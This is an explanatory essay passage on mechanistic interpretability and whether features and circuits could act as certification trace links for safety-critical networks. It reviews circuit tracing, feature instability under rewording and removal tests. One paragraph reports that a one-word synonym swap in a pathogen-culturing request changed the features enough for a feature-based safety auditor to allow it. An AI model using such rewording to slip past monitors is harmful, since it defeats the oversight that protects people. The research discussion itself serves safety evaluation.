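Suppose a layer has two neurons with activities (3, 2), and the autoencoder has learned three features (the names and numbers are invented):

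| Feature | Pattern | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Leg | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Stripe | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Both solutions rebuild (3, 2) exactly. A common training penalty on total feature activity favours the one with the wheel, because its total is 3 instead of 5. The lower total makes that solution simpler, but the network may still process the activity as legs and stripes.

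A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes GPT-2 small, an early language model, as a graph of 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks of ordinary neurons. About 32,000 connections link them. To test a circuit, researchers keep its connections and replace the signals on all the others with signals from an input that does not trigger the behaviour. If the model's prediction barely changes, they call the circuit faithful. *MechRL* trained a program to remove connections. The program found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and for one it had not seen in training.

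In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replace the blocks of ordinary neurons in a language model with a substitute made of features, which are easier to interpret. They then draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the output for a particular prompt. A similar graph for a pedestrian detector might run from "leg" and "head" to "person" to the box around the pedestrian. That graph would be the nearest thing to a trace from a requirement to an implementation.

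### How much a circuit explains

These graphs describe the substitute, so their value depends on how well the substitute matches the original model. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's largest substitute matched the original model's top prediction for the next word on 50% of prompts. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph does not explain why the model gave weight to one word and not another.

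*Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports that open-source software can now draw such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The graphs include "error nodes" for activity that the features fail to rebuild. These nodes usefully show what is left unexplained, much like a list of code without a requirement. But an error node contains only numbers, so an engineer can't read it the way a programmer can read unexplained code.

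Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, using nine substitutes for five language models. For the autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 in place, averaged over the layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about five. The most stable substitute kept about 18 after a synonym replacement and 14 after a full rephrasing.

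In one example, the strongest features of a sentence about culturing a pathogen were about the pathogen. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the strongest features to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word changes. Ladner and Althoff also retrained an autoencoder to stay close to the model under rewording, which cut the largest mismatch they could not rule out by about 90%. Even so, they could prove survival for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

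Circuits also depend heavily on the examples researchers use to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. Circuits in three language models scored between 0.60 and 1.06 on the tasks used to find them, and between −0.47 and 0.55 on other tasks. When the researchers mixed examples from two tasks, they often got one circuit that scored well on both. Someone who did not know the examples were mixed could take the circuit for a single mechanism.

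*GKnow* (2026) points out that a circuit found for one task can score higher on a second task than the circuit found for that second task. If the tasks were two safety requirements, an assessor could not tell which circuit belonged to which requirement.

Little of this work studies systems similar to a safety-critical camera. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, concentrates on transformers, and the safety applications it covers include erasing concepts, editing knowledge and monitoring. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in a model that generates images rather than recognising what is in them. When the researchers disabled features in the original model, the circuit graph predicted the effects well where it showed a strong influence. A similar experiment on a pedestrian detector seems feasible, but there appears to be no published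 case of a developer using circuits to certify one.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a different kind of certificate, which shows when a finding about one input also holds for similar inputs. The paper provides this for attention in two small language models and leaves whole circuits to future work.

### What a usable trace would need

A link to part of a network would have to meet three conditions before an assessor could use it like a link to code.

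A trace link must be complete, meaning that it leads to everything that affects the required behaviour. Suppose an engineer traces the collision timer's requirement to neuron A, which compares the distance with the speed. The link omits neuron B, which suppresses alerts at low speeds, so a reviewer who followed it would miss the fault. The link still looks right because the timer never gives an alert without A.

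A requirement can be traced to a part of the network only if removing that part also removes the required behaviour. The usual circuit test instead keeps the circuit and disables the rest of the network. This shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it. If a detector has one circuit that recognises people by their heads and another that recognises them by their legs, each could pass the test, yet the detector might still recognise an adult in full view with either one removed.

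A removal test can also mislead because it puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. The network may fail because of that state, even if the removed part had nothing to do with the behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts such a test as valid only if developers trained the model on the altered states. A team that wants to use removal tests may have to plan for them before training.

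Finally, the link must survive retraining, or engineers must at least be able to tell when it no longer holds. A comment with a requirement's identifier stays with its function when a programmer edits the code, but neurons have no fixed roles. If A and B swap places along with their weights, the timer behaves exactly as before, but a link to "the first neuron" now points to the wrong one. Sun (2025) proposes a measure of stability in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, but it concerns whether one model reasons consistently, not whether a circuit reappears after retraining.

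| | Formal proof | Prophecy's rules | Features and circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the requirement links to | The whole network | A pattern of neurons in one layer | Named features and their connections |
| Completeness | Every input in the region, but no parts | Only inputs that match a rule | Poor: much of the model's activity remains unexplained |
| Removal test | Does not apply | Not part of the method | Possible, but often only the reverse test |
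| After retraining | Engineers repeat the proof | Engineers derive and prove the rules again | Engineers search again, and may find a different circuit |

None of the three approaches meets all the conditions. This matters less for a network with a few numerical inputs, because engineers can repeat the proofs after every retraining. At 116 seconds each, all 186 ACAS Xu checks take at most six hours. A new counterexample shows which requirement the retrained network breaks.

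Engineers can't yet replace the missing trace for a pedestrian detector in this way. A circuit could still help them find faults. If it showed that the detector relies on a feature for crosswalk stripes, they would know what to test next. But if the circuit contained no such feature, they could not use that as evidence that the detector is safe, because the detector might still rely on stripes through a part of the network that the circuit leaves out.
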